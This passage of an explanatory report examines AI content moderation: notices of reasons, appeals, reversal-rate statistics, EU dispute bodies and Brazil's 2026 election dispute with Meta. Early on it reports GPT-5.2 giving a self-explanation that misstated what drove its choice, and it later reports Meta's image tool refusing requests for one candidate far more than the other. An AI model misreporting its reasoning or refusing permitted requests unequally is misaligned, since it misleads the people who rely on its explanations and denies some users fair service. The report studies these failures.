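For example, if explanations raise the share from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so *G* is 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about how they decide.

However, 5–15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Newer models may do better, and the study did not cover moderation. But at the same rate, a million removals would produce 50,000 to 150,000 seriously misleading explanations.

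### What a notice can honestly offer

A causal explanation describes what produced the decision, such as the words that triggered it. A justification shows that the decision follows from the rule and the facts of the post. The platform's engineers need the causes to repair the system. The woman mainly needs a justification, because she can check it using only the rule and her own post.

Perhaps the model flagged the post because of the slur alone, and her caption had no effect on the result. Then the sentence about clause 3 in the detailed notice does not describe how the model produced that result. The platform still uses the sentence to defend the removal, and she can show that it is false. The notice is honest as long as the platform presents the sentence as its own position ("we decided that your caption does neither") and doesn't claim to know how the model produced its result.

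Brandes tested this difference with invented decision records. In one, the decision-maker had misapplied a rule but recorded everything truthfully. The record passed all the automatic checks, but a reader who applied the stated rule to the listed evidence could find the mistake. In another, somebody had rewritten a split vote as unanimous, and nothing in the record showed the change. Similarly, the woman can check the argument about her caption, but only the platform's logs can confirm that no person reviewed her post.

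The platform also has to settle on its reasons when it makes a decision. Brandes draws on US administrative law, where courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time and distrust reasons added later. Platforms are not government agencies, but the same danger applies, because a company that can give a new reason after every complaint will always be able to defend its decision. The system should therefore store the clause, the words at issue and the exception with the verdict, and use that record to write the notice.

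A platform can test the stated reason before it sends the notice. If the reason is the caption, software can add "I received this message" to a copy of the post and run it again. If the model still returns VIOLATES, the reason is at best incomplete, and a person should review the post. The test takes one extra run per removal. A changed verdict would show that the advice implied by the notice works, though it would not prove that the caption caused the first verdict.

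A true explanation of a decision can still be bad advice about how to change it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that is refused public housing because its assets are over the limit. The family also owns a suitable home, which would disqualify it even if its assets were under the limit. If the explanation mentions only the assets, the family can reduce them, apply again and be refused again.

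Suppose that the platform's privacy rule forbids showing a private person's name, and the woman's screenshot shows one. Her post then has two separate grounds for removal. If the notice names only the slur, she may blur the slur, post the screenshot again and have it removed again because of the name. In general, changing the facts that a notice cites can keep a post up only if the notice cites at least one fact from each set of facts that is enough for removal.

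Arunkumar V tested 20 LLMs on rules for benefits and computer access. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would still have left a person who acted on them with a refusal. The leading commercial models did much better than the small open ones, but they too failed on many cases with four or more separate reasons. Asking for every rule that applied helped all the open models that had room to improve. A moderation notice should therefore list every ground. It should also make clear when no edit will help. If the woman wants to show who sent the message, blurring his name defeats her purpose, and she is better off appealing.

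Explanations of individual removals, even complete and correct ones, cannot show whether a system protects groups equally. A system could catch nearly every slur against one group and miss most slurs against another, while giving everyone whose post it removed a complete and correct explanation. The platform has to look for this pattern with tests, such as swapping the group named in a post and checking whether the decision changes.

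### Whether reasons help people cheat

Platforms have a serious objection to detailed notices: people who want to break the rules will learn from them. A spammer who gets a precise reason for each removal can adjust the wording until a message passes, then send it a million times. For this reason, the DSA does not require platforms to send a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content.

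The objection that detailed notices help people evade detection is weaker for hate speech, because someone who sends a slur already knows which word is offensive. People also learned to avoid detection long before notices became detailed. The Oversight Board lists "unalive" for death, "c0vid" for Covid, and anti-vaccine groups that called themselves "dinner parties". Meta's alerts even let people test a post before publishing it. In twelve weeks of 2023, 17 million of those alerts concerned the bullying rule. Meta evidently thought that helping people follow the rules was worth giving some help to people trying to evade them.

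It matters whether the notice reveals the rule or how the detector works. A tax office publishes the tax rules but not how it picks returns to audit. Similarly, the woman needs to know that clause 3 covers screenshots of messages she received, but not that her post scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80, or which spellings the classifier misses. Someone who reads the rule and takes the slur out of a post is doing what the rule was meant to achieve.

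Clause 3 is the difficult case because anyone who reads it learns that they can disguise their own slur by writing "Got this from my landlord" above it. Hiding the exception would stop some people from doing this, but it would also stop people like the woman from using it, and they would be more likely to be deterred than someone determined to post abuse. A better defence is to look at the account as well as the post, since someone who shares twenty abusive messages a day, each attributed to a different landlord, probably didn't receive them.

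Secrecy also makes detection harder, because users who suspect hidden censorship disguise innocent posts, as some did in North Africa. A platform may still have good reason to withhold a detail, for example when it is investigating a network of fake accounts. It can then say in the notice that it has withheld something, so that the user knows to ask about it on appeal.

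## Running an appeal that can change the outcome

A precise notice helps the woman only if somebody considers her reply. In 2025 and 2026, many people who lost Facebook or Instagram accounts had their appeals rejected within minutes, waited months for an answer, or could reach only a chatbot. More is at stake in appealing an account ban than a removed screenshot, because the user can lose years of photographs, contacts and customers at once.

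### Bans that appeals failed to correct

More than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about bans they considered wrong, many of whom Meta had accused of child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a 21-year-old woman in Texas who never learned which post had led to her ban. She wondered whether software had misjudged her age in a picture of her and a friend in bikini tops. A former teacher in London spent a month appealing against the same accusation. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked his case and confirmed the violation, yet Instagram later restored the account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, the company banned him again.

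In California, Meta took down the accounts of a children's gym during a crackdown on predatory behaviour. The owner's appeals failed, and *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (Woodrow, 2025) reports that Meta admitted the error only after a television station stepped in. In Calgary, Meta accused a musician of breaking its child exploitation rule. He expected an answer to his appeal in one or two days but had heard nothing after about 130 days, according to CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*.

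Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March 2026, citing its rules on fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that uncovered the case. The investigation also found a community organiser whom Meta had accused of sharing child exploitation material after hackers seized her accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the Times intervened.

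In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a Facebook account containing 20 years of memories. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that she could reach only AI chatbots. According to *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), CBC News reported that Meta closed her appeal within minutes, and that when she paid for enhanced support she got another chatbot.

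Journalists choose striking cases, so these stories can't show how often Meta bans people wrongly. In 2025, Meta denied that it had a wider problem with Facebook and Instagram accounts. It also pointed out that its older tools, not its new AI systems, had banned all five accounts that the Times asked about. That answers criticism of the new AI systems, but the appeals still failed.

It is also unclear who decided these appeals. Meta says people make the final ruling on appeals against disabled accounts, but Notebookcheck notes that this fits poorly with users' experience. Constantin writes that Meta gave AI more power over such appeals in March. Banned users cannot find out which description is correct. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

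### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a ban

Until 2026 the Oversight Board could review individual posts but not account bans. Meta then referred a ban to it as a pilot case, which the Board decided on 4 June in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist, and a third called her a "whore". Meta also referred a post with an anti-gay slur and one with a sexual image.

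The Board upheld the ban because the bullseye posts were credible threats of severe violence, but it found serious faults in how Meta had reached the decision. Meta did not review either threat promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Even then, it missed the threats on the first complaint and found them on the second. Both the journalist and the gym owner, whose wrongful ban was lifted with a television station's help, needed more than the ordinary reporting and appeal channels to get the right decision.

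The Board also thought the delay harmed the account holder, since earlier action might have given him more chances to change. Meta had restricted his account ten times, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live. Instagram has no temporary suspension for breaking the rules, so the next step up was a permanent ban. The rules are also hard to follow. On one page of Meta's site, a 30-day restriction on creating content starts at five strikes, and on another it starts at ten.

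The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, mostly from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. A researcher also told the Board that study participants had pressed an "Appeal" button that did nothing or opened a blank page. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the number indicates how strongly users feel but not how many bans are mistaken.

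The decision sets out five principles for Meta and other companies:

- Publish clear and complete rules on when an account can be disabled for good.
- Give users detailed reasons, including any part that automation or a government request played.
- Share information with other companies about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
- Offer fair and effective appeals, in which users can give written reasons and people review the borderline cases first.
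- Publish detailed figures on disabled accounts.

The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, although the digital rights group SMEX refers to its "recommendations". The principles do not bind Meta, and users still cannot take their own bans to the Board. McConnell, writing as a Board member in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, hopes to build on the case and credits Meta with a support assistant that helps users track an appeal and see why Meta removed a post.

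### What EU law requires of an appeal

Article 20 of the EU's DSA requires platforms to give users at least six months to complain free of charge, although small companies are exempt. According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay" if a complaint shows it was wrong. It must also send a reasoned answer and mention the outside bodies that can hear the dispute. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

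This rules out a system in which one model removes the woman's screenshot and another rejects her appeal with no person involved. How much a person has to do is less clear. A reviewer who approves 400 model verdicts an hour is technically involved, and so is a manager who checks a sample once a week. The law leaves room for a company to argue that either is enough.

Article 12 addresses the chatbot problem by requiring a service to give users a point of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Ault lives in Canada, so neither article protects her.

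### Who may appeal, and what they may say

The woman should be able to appeal against the removal of her screenshot. If she had instead reported the man's message and the platform had left it up, she would have just as good a reason to object. The DSA covers both cases. There is also evidence that appeals by people who report posts are worth hearing. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that it found the platform wrong in 63% of the disputes it examined about posts left up, compared with 52% for posts taken down.

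The drawback is that hostile users can appeal too. The man and twenty friends could report her screenshot and contest every decision to leave it up. A platform can limit this by combining all complaints about one post into a single case and hearing each side once. The DSA also lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who keep sending obviously unfounded ones.

A single appeal is not enough when the facts change. In a comment to the Oversight Board, a user described losing an Instagram account more than 15 years old over copyright complaints that the rights holder later withdrew. The user submitted the official retraction notices, but the account stayed disabled, and the process appeared to allow only one appeal. Allowing another appeal when there is new evidence would solve this without letting people repeat the same argument indefinitely.

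An appeal should also let the user add a written explanation. The Board says an appeal is not effective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. The woman's explanation changes the input because she can point out that her caption reports having received the message, so clause 3 applies. An LLM or a person can then check that against the rule. The Board also suggests letting users choose labels such as "it's satire", which would make appeals easier to sort and help people who don't write well.

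Users can lie in a text box, and reading what they write takes time. Evidence also suggests that the chance to object does less for users' trust than designers hope. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran an online experiment in which people contested a moderation decision through different forms of appeal. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs improved participants' ratings of how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision-making was, or how much control they felt they had.

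The participants' comments may help explain this. They disputed the decision itself, but many also objected to the purpose of moderating content, to the use of automation, or to the inconsistency of the whole system. Such objections are about legitimacy, and an appeal against a single decision can't settle them. For example, reviewing whether a post broke clause 1 doesn't address the objection that clause 1 should not exist, or that no machine should apply it.

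The experiment measured how people felt, not whether appeals corrected mistakes. An appeal that restores the woman's post helps her even if she still distrusts the company. But a platform should not expect an appeal button to make people accept its decisions.

### A reviewer who can disagree

The person who hears the appeal may defer to the automated decision. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. Monitoring a cockpit is different from reading a post, but a moderator with a long queue and a verdict on the screen has similar reasons to trust the software.

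The London teacher's case is consistent with this, since a human check confirmed a ban that Instagram later called a mistake. But the reviewer may instead have made an ordinary error or seen only part of the file.

A platform that only counts correct decisions won't notice when reviewers defer to the software. If the software was right in 80% of appealed cases, a reviewer who always agrees with it will be right 80% of the time without correcting a single error.

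The best remedy is to hide the model's verdict, score and reasons until the reviewer has read the post, the rule and the user's argument and recorded a decision. If the two decisions differ, the reviewer can look again, and a second person can settle the difficult cases.

A reviewer who can't see the model's verdict may also miss the evidence behind it, such as the same message posted from forty accounts, so the platform has to show that evidence while hiding the verdict. The reviewer also knows that a post in the appeals queue was probably removed. Mixing in posts that nobody has removed makes that assumption less reliable. The platform can also add wrongful removals that experts have already identified and count how many each reviewer catches.

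A human reviewer can also defer to an earlier human decision, or defend their own. SMEX points out that in October 2025 the Oversight Board recommended that nobody hear an appeal against their own decision.

Having a person read every appeal from users in the EU would take about 1,530 reviewers across all the platforms, at two minutes per appeal and 150 hours a month per reviewer. This estimate is based on the 165 million decisions that users appealed inside the platforms in roughly the first two years of the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The actual number would be higher, because difficult cases take longer and small languages need reviewers who may be idle half the day. Even so, cost is not an obvious reason for the largest companies to leave appeals to software.

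An LLM can still help by translating a post, finding the relevant clause, and restoring a post at once when the user is plainly right. It makes sense to let software grant appeals but never reject them. People would then spend their time on the cases where the user stands to lose. Some rule-breakers would learn which excuses the software accepts, so staff would have to check a sample of the posts it restores.

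### Deadlines, and what happens in the meantime

Ault's appeal ended within minutes, while the Calgary musician's was still open after four months. The DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way but sets no deadline. A platform could set its own limits, for example one day for appeals about posts on current events, three days for other posts and a week for accounts. Even one day would have been too long for the protest coalition whose Instagram account Meta suspended for 90 minutes on its day of action. Urgent cases therefore need a faster queue, and users need a way to explain why their case is urgent.

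Short deadlines can also hurry reviewers, which makes them more likely to accept the machine's decision. And a deadline has little effect if nothing happens when the platform misses it. The simplest consequence is to restore the post automatically. That encourages the company to hire enough reviewers, but also encourages spammers to flood the queue. The platform could exempt categories in which a wrongful restoration would be dangerous, such as threats and intimate images.

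The platform also has to decide whether the woman's post stays down while she waits. Her explanation is evidence, so if her post scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80, even a slightly persuasive appeal should bring the estimated probability of a violation below the threshold. Under its own weights, the platform should then restore the post. It could add a warning screen and stop recommending the post until a person has looked at it. The bullseye posts should stay down during an appeal, because leaving a credible threat online for three days could get the journalist killed.

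Platforms have options between fully restoring an account and banning it completely. The Board suggests a read-only mode as a penalty, and this mode would also suit the period when a user is waiting for an appeal decision. Users who cannot post could still download photographs, tell friends how to reach them and see the status of the appeal. At the least, the platform should delete nothing until the appeal and any outside review are over.

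Hacked accounts need more care, because restoring an account quickly may return it to the thief. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. A human reviewer should therefore confirm who owns a hacked account before anyone regains control of it, even though this slows appeals by honest users.

### The answer, and the other people it affects

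The reply to an appeal should answer the user's argument. If the woman wrote that clause 3 covers her caption and the platform still disagrees, it has to explain why clause 3 doesn't apply. Repeating the original notice would not show that anyone had considered her point. Writing such replies takes longer than choosing a template, and a clumsy sentence may end up in a newspaper or a court file. But reviewers who have to explain a rejection in writing will sometimes realize that the user was right.

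If she wins, the platform should restore the post, remove the strike from her account and lift every penalty that followed from it. Platforms do not always do this. One commenter told the Oversight Board that Meta had cleared a Facebook post of a child exploitation charge and restored the account, but left the linked Instagram account disabled with no way to appeal. The system should also record why she won, so that the same picture or login does not set off the same ban a week later.

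If the model ignored the caption on the woman's screenshot, it probably ignored the captions on many other users' screenshots too. The platform can search for recent removals under clause 1 in which the slur appears only in a screenshot, and run those posts through the model again with a corrected prompt. The Colombian cartoon kept causing removals even though nearly all the appeals about it succeeded. A rule suspending an image's entry in the bank after a handful of successful appeals would have stopped this early.

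Correcting cases in bulk also spreads mistakes, because one bad reversal can put thousands of abusive posts back online. Staff should check a sample of the matching posts by hand and restore the rest only if nearly all of the sample had been wrongly removed.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them by mistake. Users appeal 10,000 of the mistaken removals and win 6,000 of those appeals. The other 94,000 mistakes stand, 4,000 because the appeal failed and 90,000 because nobody appealed.

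The error rate in this example is 10%, and the wronged users who appealed won 60% of the time. The platform would publish neither number, because it doesn't know which appeals are justified. Suppose another 20,000 people whose posts did break a rule also appeal, and 1,500 of them win by mistake. The platform then reports 7,500 reversals in 30,000 appeals, and nobody could work out the 10% error rate from that 25% reversal rate.

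If *E* is the number of wrongful removals, *a* the share of wronged users who appeal and *c* the share of those who win, the number of errors left standing is

*E*(1 − *ac*).

In the example, *a* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.6, which leaves 100,000 × 0.94 = 94,000 errors. Flawless reviewers would raise *c* to 1 and still leave 90,000. If the same imperfect reviewers heard appeals from half of the wronged users, 70,000 would remain. So getting more people to appeal, with clear notices and buttons that work, helps more than perfecting the review of the few who do. Correcting similar cases also helps people who never complained. If each of the 6,000 successful appeals helped the platform find five other wrongful removals, it would correct another 30,000 errors and leave 64,000.

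A reversal rate can improve while the system gets worse. If a company hides its appeal form, it may hear only from the most determined users with the clearest cases, and reverse 90% of those decisions. Reviewers who always agree with the machine produce a reversal rate of zero, which the company could present as proof of accuracy.

To measure the error rate, a platform has to randomly sample its removals, whether or not anyone appealed, and have qualified people judge them. If 100 out of 1,000 are wrong, the error rate is about 10%, give or take two percentage points.

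Published figures need the same caution. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, or almost 50 million. That many reversals is a good reason to require appeals, but it does not mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong. TikTok reinstated 6.3 million videos between April and June 2026, about 3% of its removals, but the share of wrongful removals could be much higher if few people appealed.

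### Taking the dispute to an outside body

A user in the EU who loses an appeal, or never gets an answer, can turn to an independent dispute body under Article 21 of the DSA. The platform pays most of the cost. National regulators certify the bodies, which have up to 90 days to decide an ordinary case. Their decisions do not bind the platform, but it has to engage with them in good faith. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine certified bodies in eight countries. Some of the team work for one of these bodies, the Berlin-based User Rights, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth.

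Appeals Centre Europe, which Ireland's media regulator certified, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and has received more than 65,000 since it opened in November 2024, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). It asks the platform for the disputed post and compares the platform's decision with the platform's rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour.

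The available reversal rates differ widely because they count different things:

| Who reports it | Which cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Appeals inside the platforms, over about two years | 30% |
| European Commission | Closed cases at dispute bodies about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Cases in which it saw the content, April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |
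| Appeals Centre Europe | Cases in which it saw the content, October 2025 to September 2026 | 74% |
| Eder and colleagues | All concluded cases at User Rights, 2025 | 84.4% |
| Eder and colleagues | User Rights cases with a full legal review, 2025 | 72.1% |

The rise from 59% to 74% at the Appeals Centre may reflect a shift in its caseload towards scams rather than worse decisions by platforms. The earlier report covers only 45 reviewed cases of suspected scams that platforms had left up. The newer one covers more than 1,000, and the Centre found that 86% of those posts broke the rules, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*. So many easy cases would raise the average even if platforms treated every kind of post as before.

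The relevant figure for someone in the woman's position is much lower and rests on few cases. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre examined 77 posts that platforms had removed as hate speech and disagreed with 35 of the removals, or 45%. It disagreed with the platform in 70% of the 1,433 cases where content reported as hate speech had been left up.

Default decisions can make the system look more effective than it is. In the same twelve months the Centre made more than 10,200 decisions, and 72% of them were defaults. If defaults counted as reversals, platforms would have lost 88% of the time. But a default does not mean anyone found the platform wrong, and a company that would not send the Centre the post may not restore it either.

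People who have lost an account do worst. More than 5,000 of their disputes were eligible by March 2026, but the Centre had received enough material to examine fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of those. That figure is hard to interpret because the platforms chose which files to send and may have sent the ones they could defend. In some cases they told the Centre they could not find the content, and in others they sent only the user's profile text.

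The Centre has since noticed some improvement at Meta, but not at Google. Over the latest twelve months, it asked Google for more than 850 items and received two. In 2025, according to Black Belt News Network, a YouTube spokesperson said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data. That concern is legitimate, since a removed video may show other people, but it would be more convincing if the company had offered a secure way to view the material.

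Winning an appeal does not guarantee that anything changes. Eder and colleagues report that content ended up as User Rights had decided almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% at Meta, including cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. The Appeals Centre still lacks consistent data on these outcomes. *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement* (Tar, 2026) reports that the European Commission has commissioned a study of the dispute bodies that covers data-sharing and the enforcement of their decisions.

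The system can work when a platform cooperates. A TikTok user in Romania who had lost an account over alleged hate speech complained in March 2025, and the Centre received the post in May. It found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike, and TikTok did. But appeals are still too slow. The Centre took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026 and has since cut that by about two weeks, but even seven weeks is a long time for a shop that sells through Instagram to wait.

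Many disputes do not need an outside ruling. User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. In 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, the platform reversed itself at that stage. The rate was above half at one platform and around 2% at another. Some companies may give in to avoid the trouble of a full procedure, but many of these users were probably right. The platforms already had the posts and their own rules, and could have reached the same result when the users first appealed.

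## Checking the system from outside

An appeal settles one case. If the woman wins her appeal, she still doesn't know whether the platform makes the same mistake more often in her language than in others. The reviewer who restored her post probably doesn't know either, because reviewers see only disputed decisions.

Suppose a platform removes 300 of 10,000 Arabic posts that break no rule, and 100 of 10,000 such posts in English. If users appeal 10% of the Arabic removals and 30% of the English ones, reviewers receive 30 appeals for each language. They could decide all 60 correctly without noticing that the platform wrongly removes three times as many Arabic posts.

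Complaints can also suggest a pattern that isn't there. A party that asks its supporters to send in their removed posts will soon have hundreds of examples, even if its opponents have just as many removed and never count them.

### What an outsider needs

To find a pattern, an outsider needs the rule the system applied, including any prompt and thresholds. Without it, nobody can tell a biased decision from the correct application of a bad rule. If someone had deleted clause 3 from the prompt, removing the woman's screenshot would be correct under the remaining rules, and the complaint should go to whoever deleted the clause.

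The outsider also needs a random sample of decisions, including the text of the posts and some posts that stayed up. In the example above, 1,000 innocent posts in each language would contain about 30 wrongful removals in Arabic and 10 in English. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap of two percentage points, because its standard error is only about 0.6 points. Some removed posts are private or illegal, so people may have to read them in a secure room and leave without copies.

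Platforms should publish error rates for each group, along with the number of decisions each rate is based on. Language and country are easy to record, but religion and politics are harder because a list of users' beliefs would be dangerous, even if a platform made it to show that its system was fair. For those groups, outsiders can test the system by submitting pairs of posts that differ only in the group named and comparing the decisions.

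Finally, an outsider needs a dated log of changes to the model, the prompt and the thresholds. Dai and colleagues could tell when GPT-4.1's refusals jumped but could not explain why. A log also helps to test a company's claim that a technical fault was to blame, since a fault has a beginning, an end and a list of affected accounts.

### The dispute over Brazil's election

In October 2026, in the middle of a presidential campaign, a Brazilian court tried to get information of this kind from Meta. Brazil's top electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), had already set out in its *Portaria nº 463 de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) how platforms had to file compliance plans for the election, covering the particular risks of each service.

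Senator Flávio Bolsonaro narrowly led President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in the first round of Brazil's presidential election on 4 October, and the two went to a runoff on 25 October. On 10 October, Lula's campaign accused Meta of "algorithmic selectivity" against its posts. *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula* (Richter, 2026) reports that Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze gave the company 48 hours to explain. Bellizze asked whether Meta had limited the reach of Lula's posts, left them out of recommendations or blocked them in some places, and observed that only Meta controls the environment in question.

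The campaign alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also had an easily understood example involving Meta's automatic translation, which, according to Wallace, had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into one calling him "future president".

On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais a day. The next day, Meta denied any bias. ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026) lists Meta's explanations. Meta said one worldwide fault had frozen the view counts on Instagram videos without affecting who saw them, and another had stopped some advertisers for a day from turning existing posts into advertisements. It said a loophole involving first names and candidates' ballot numbers had led its AI tool to refuse some images of Lula, while users could still make images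 of Bolsonaro for another day. Meta did not explain why its software had recommended Bolsonaro's channels, a practice the court had ruled illegal.

The court found the response inadequate. On 19 October it gave Meta 24 hours to prove equal treatment. The daily fine would otherwise double, according to MercoPress' *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court* (2026). By that date, both campaigns had complained to the court that platforms were harming their content, EFE's *El Tribunal Electoral de Brasil da 24 horas a Meta* (2026) reports.

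Meta replied with a list of 17 measures. The court's opinion in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) records that it had issued 17 orders, so the measures were less voluntary than they sound. One measure promised that a person would review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours. *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (Savarese, 2026) also reports that Meta again denied partiality and blamed technical limitations. The promise shows that Meta can provide fast human review under court scrutiny, but it did not help ordinary supporters of either candidate who had lost their accounts.

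Two groups of prosecutors then acted separately. The electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied, partly because it had not explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. They argued that the errors differed by candidate and that this weakened the claim that the errors were merely technical. They suggested a fine but did not specify an amount, according to PB Agora's *MP Eleitoral aponta que Meta não cumpriu todas as determinações do TSE* (2026).

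Federal prosecutors filed a civil suit on 21 October over takedowns and suspensions by Meta's systems. Lusa's *Brasil* (2026) reports that the suit draws on more than a thousand cases of disproportionate moderation on Facebook and Instagram, and asks for suspended accounts to be restored, with fines of up to €88,000 per account per day. Oliveira (2026), in *Ministério Público encurrala Meta para barrar bloqueios e restrições nas eleições*, adds that some pro-Lula groups had faced accusations of terrorism. The thousand cases show that many people had a problem, but they cannot show that one side had more problems without a similar count for the other side and for everyone else.

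Lula won the runoff by more than 4.4 million votes. On 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, which news reports put at between $1.3 million and $1.5 million. According to Hughes (2026), in *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3 million for failing to comply with court orders*, the fine covered three days at 500,000 reais a day and six at a million. It equals less than four minutes of Meta's reported 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

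### What the court could establish

The court fined Meta 7.5 million reais for how it had responded to the court's orders, but had so far found no evidence that the company had tried to influence the result. According to *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens* (Macia, 2026), Meta had replaced the court's deadlines with its own, submitted reports in English and made statements too general to verify. The court refused to raise the fine to 10 million reais or to hold that Meta had offended the dignity of the justice system.

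In the dispute, Meta's own data showed that its AI tool had refused 98.1% of requests for images supporting Lula and 24.7% of those supporting Bolsonaro. Unless there were very few requests, chance cannot explain a gap that large. A loophole that Meta closed later for one candidate than for the other might explain it, if the requests were made within that day. Bellizze accepted that Meta had taken steps to narrow the gap but found no proof of identical treatment.

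Anyone could have tested the image tool by sending it the same request a hundred times with each candidate's name. The translation error is just as easy to check by putting Lula's name in the same sentence. Nobody outside Meta can test distribution this way, because only Meta has the records showing which posts its software held back and how many people saw comparable posts.

The argument about motive remains open. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo obtained internal messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that restrictions had kept Lula's accounts from boosting certain posts, while engineers blamed system failures. The prosecutors are right that errors that differ by candidate need explaining, but an unintentional fault can also affect one side more, for example if one campaign relies more on a broken advertising tool. A log of the fault and the affected accounts would help show whether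 the restrictions were deliberate.

The court could not commission that kind of investigation because it had used a summary procedure, which does not allow expert evidence and in which the complainant is expected to bring proof from the start. That procedure suits a dispute about an illegal poster, which a party can photograph, better than one about a ranking system to which the complainant has no access. The court also kept the technical documents about Meta's algorithms sealed, and Lula's campaign could see only the material that did not contain trade secrets. The public therefore knows that one tool gave unequal results and that Meta answered late and incompletely, but not whether Facebook and Instagram showed one candidate's posts to fewer people.

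### The suspension of No Kings

The No Kings coalition had even fewer means of checking Meta's decision. When Meta suspended its Instagram account on 17 October, during a day of protest that also promoted early voting, no electoral judge demanded that Meta produce records within 48 hours. Administrators could not get back into the account until several hours after it had reappeared.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone first blamed an abnormal amount of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later, he said that security software had wrongly taken the account down after detecting a tool built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in rapid bursts.

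Both explanations involve a burst of activity, but writing many posts and reading many posts would leave different traces in Meta's records. The company may have corrected its first guess in good faith as its engineers learned more. Meta admitted the mistake, and outsiders could confirm that the account had disappeared and for how long, but they could not check either explanation or find out whether the software had suspended other accounts that behaved the same way.

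The coalition also said it had received reports that Meta's platforms were suppressing its hashtag and content about early voting. Those reports could reflect deliberate suppression, the same security software, or ordinary faults that people noticed because they were already suspicious. Comparing the number of restricted posts under that hashtag with the number for a similar event would be much more useful than further statements from either side. Wallace cites an October report in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue calls reliance on automated and crowdsourced oversight during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".

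### Who can demand answers

The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Meta must respond to the Board's broader recommendations but does not have to follow them. In April 2025 the Board criticised Meta for hastily announcing looser hate speech rules, but it had no power to suspend them.

Meta pays for the Board through a trust, so it cannot stop a salary after an unwelcome ruling, though it decides whether to add money later. Its narrow remit is a bigger weakness. The Board chooses a tiny number of cases, cannot hear copyright disputes, and reviewed an account ban only because Meta referred one. Lula's campaign could not have asked it to compare the reach of two candidates. Even the Board's fast track can take up to 30 days, and Brazil's runoff came 21 days after the first vote.

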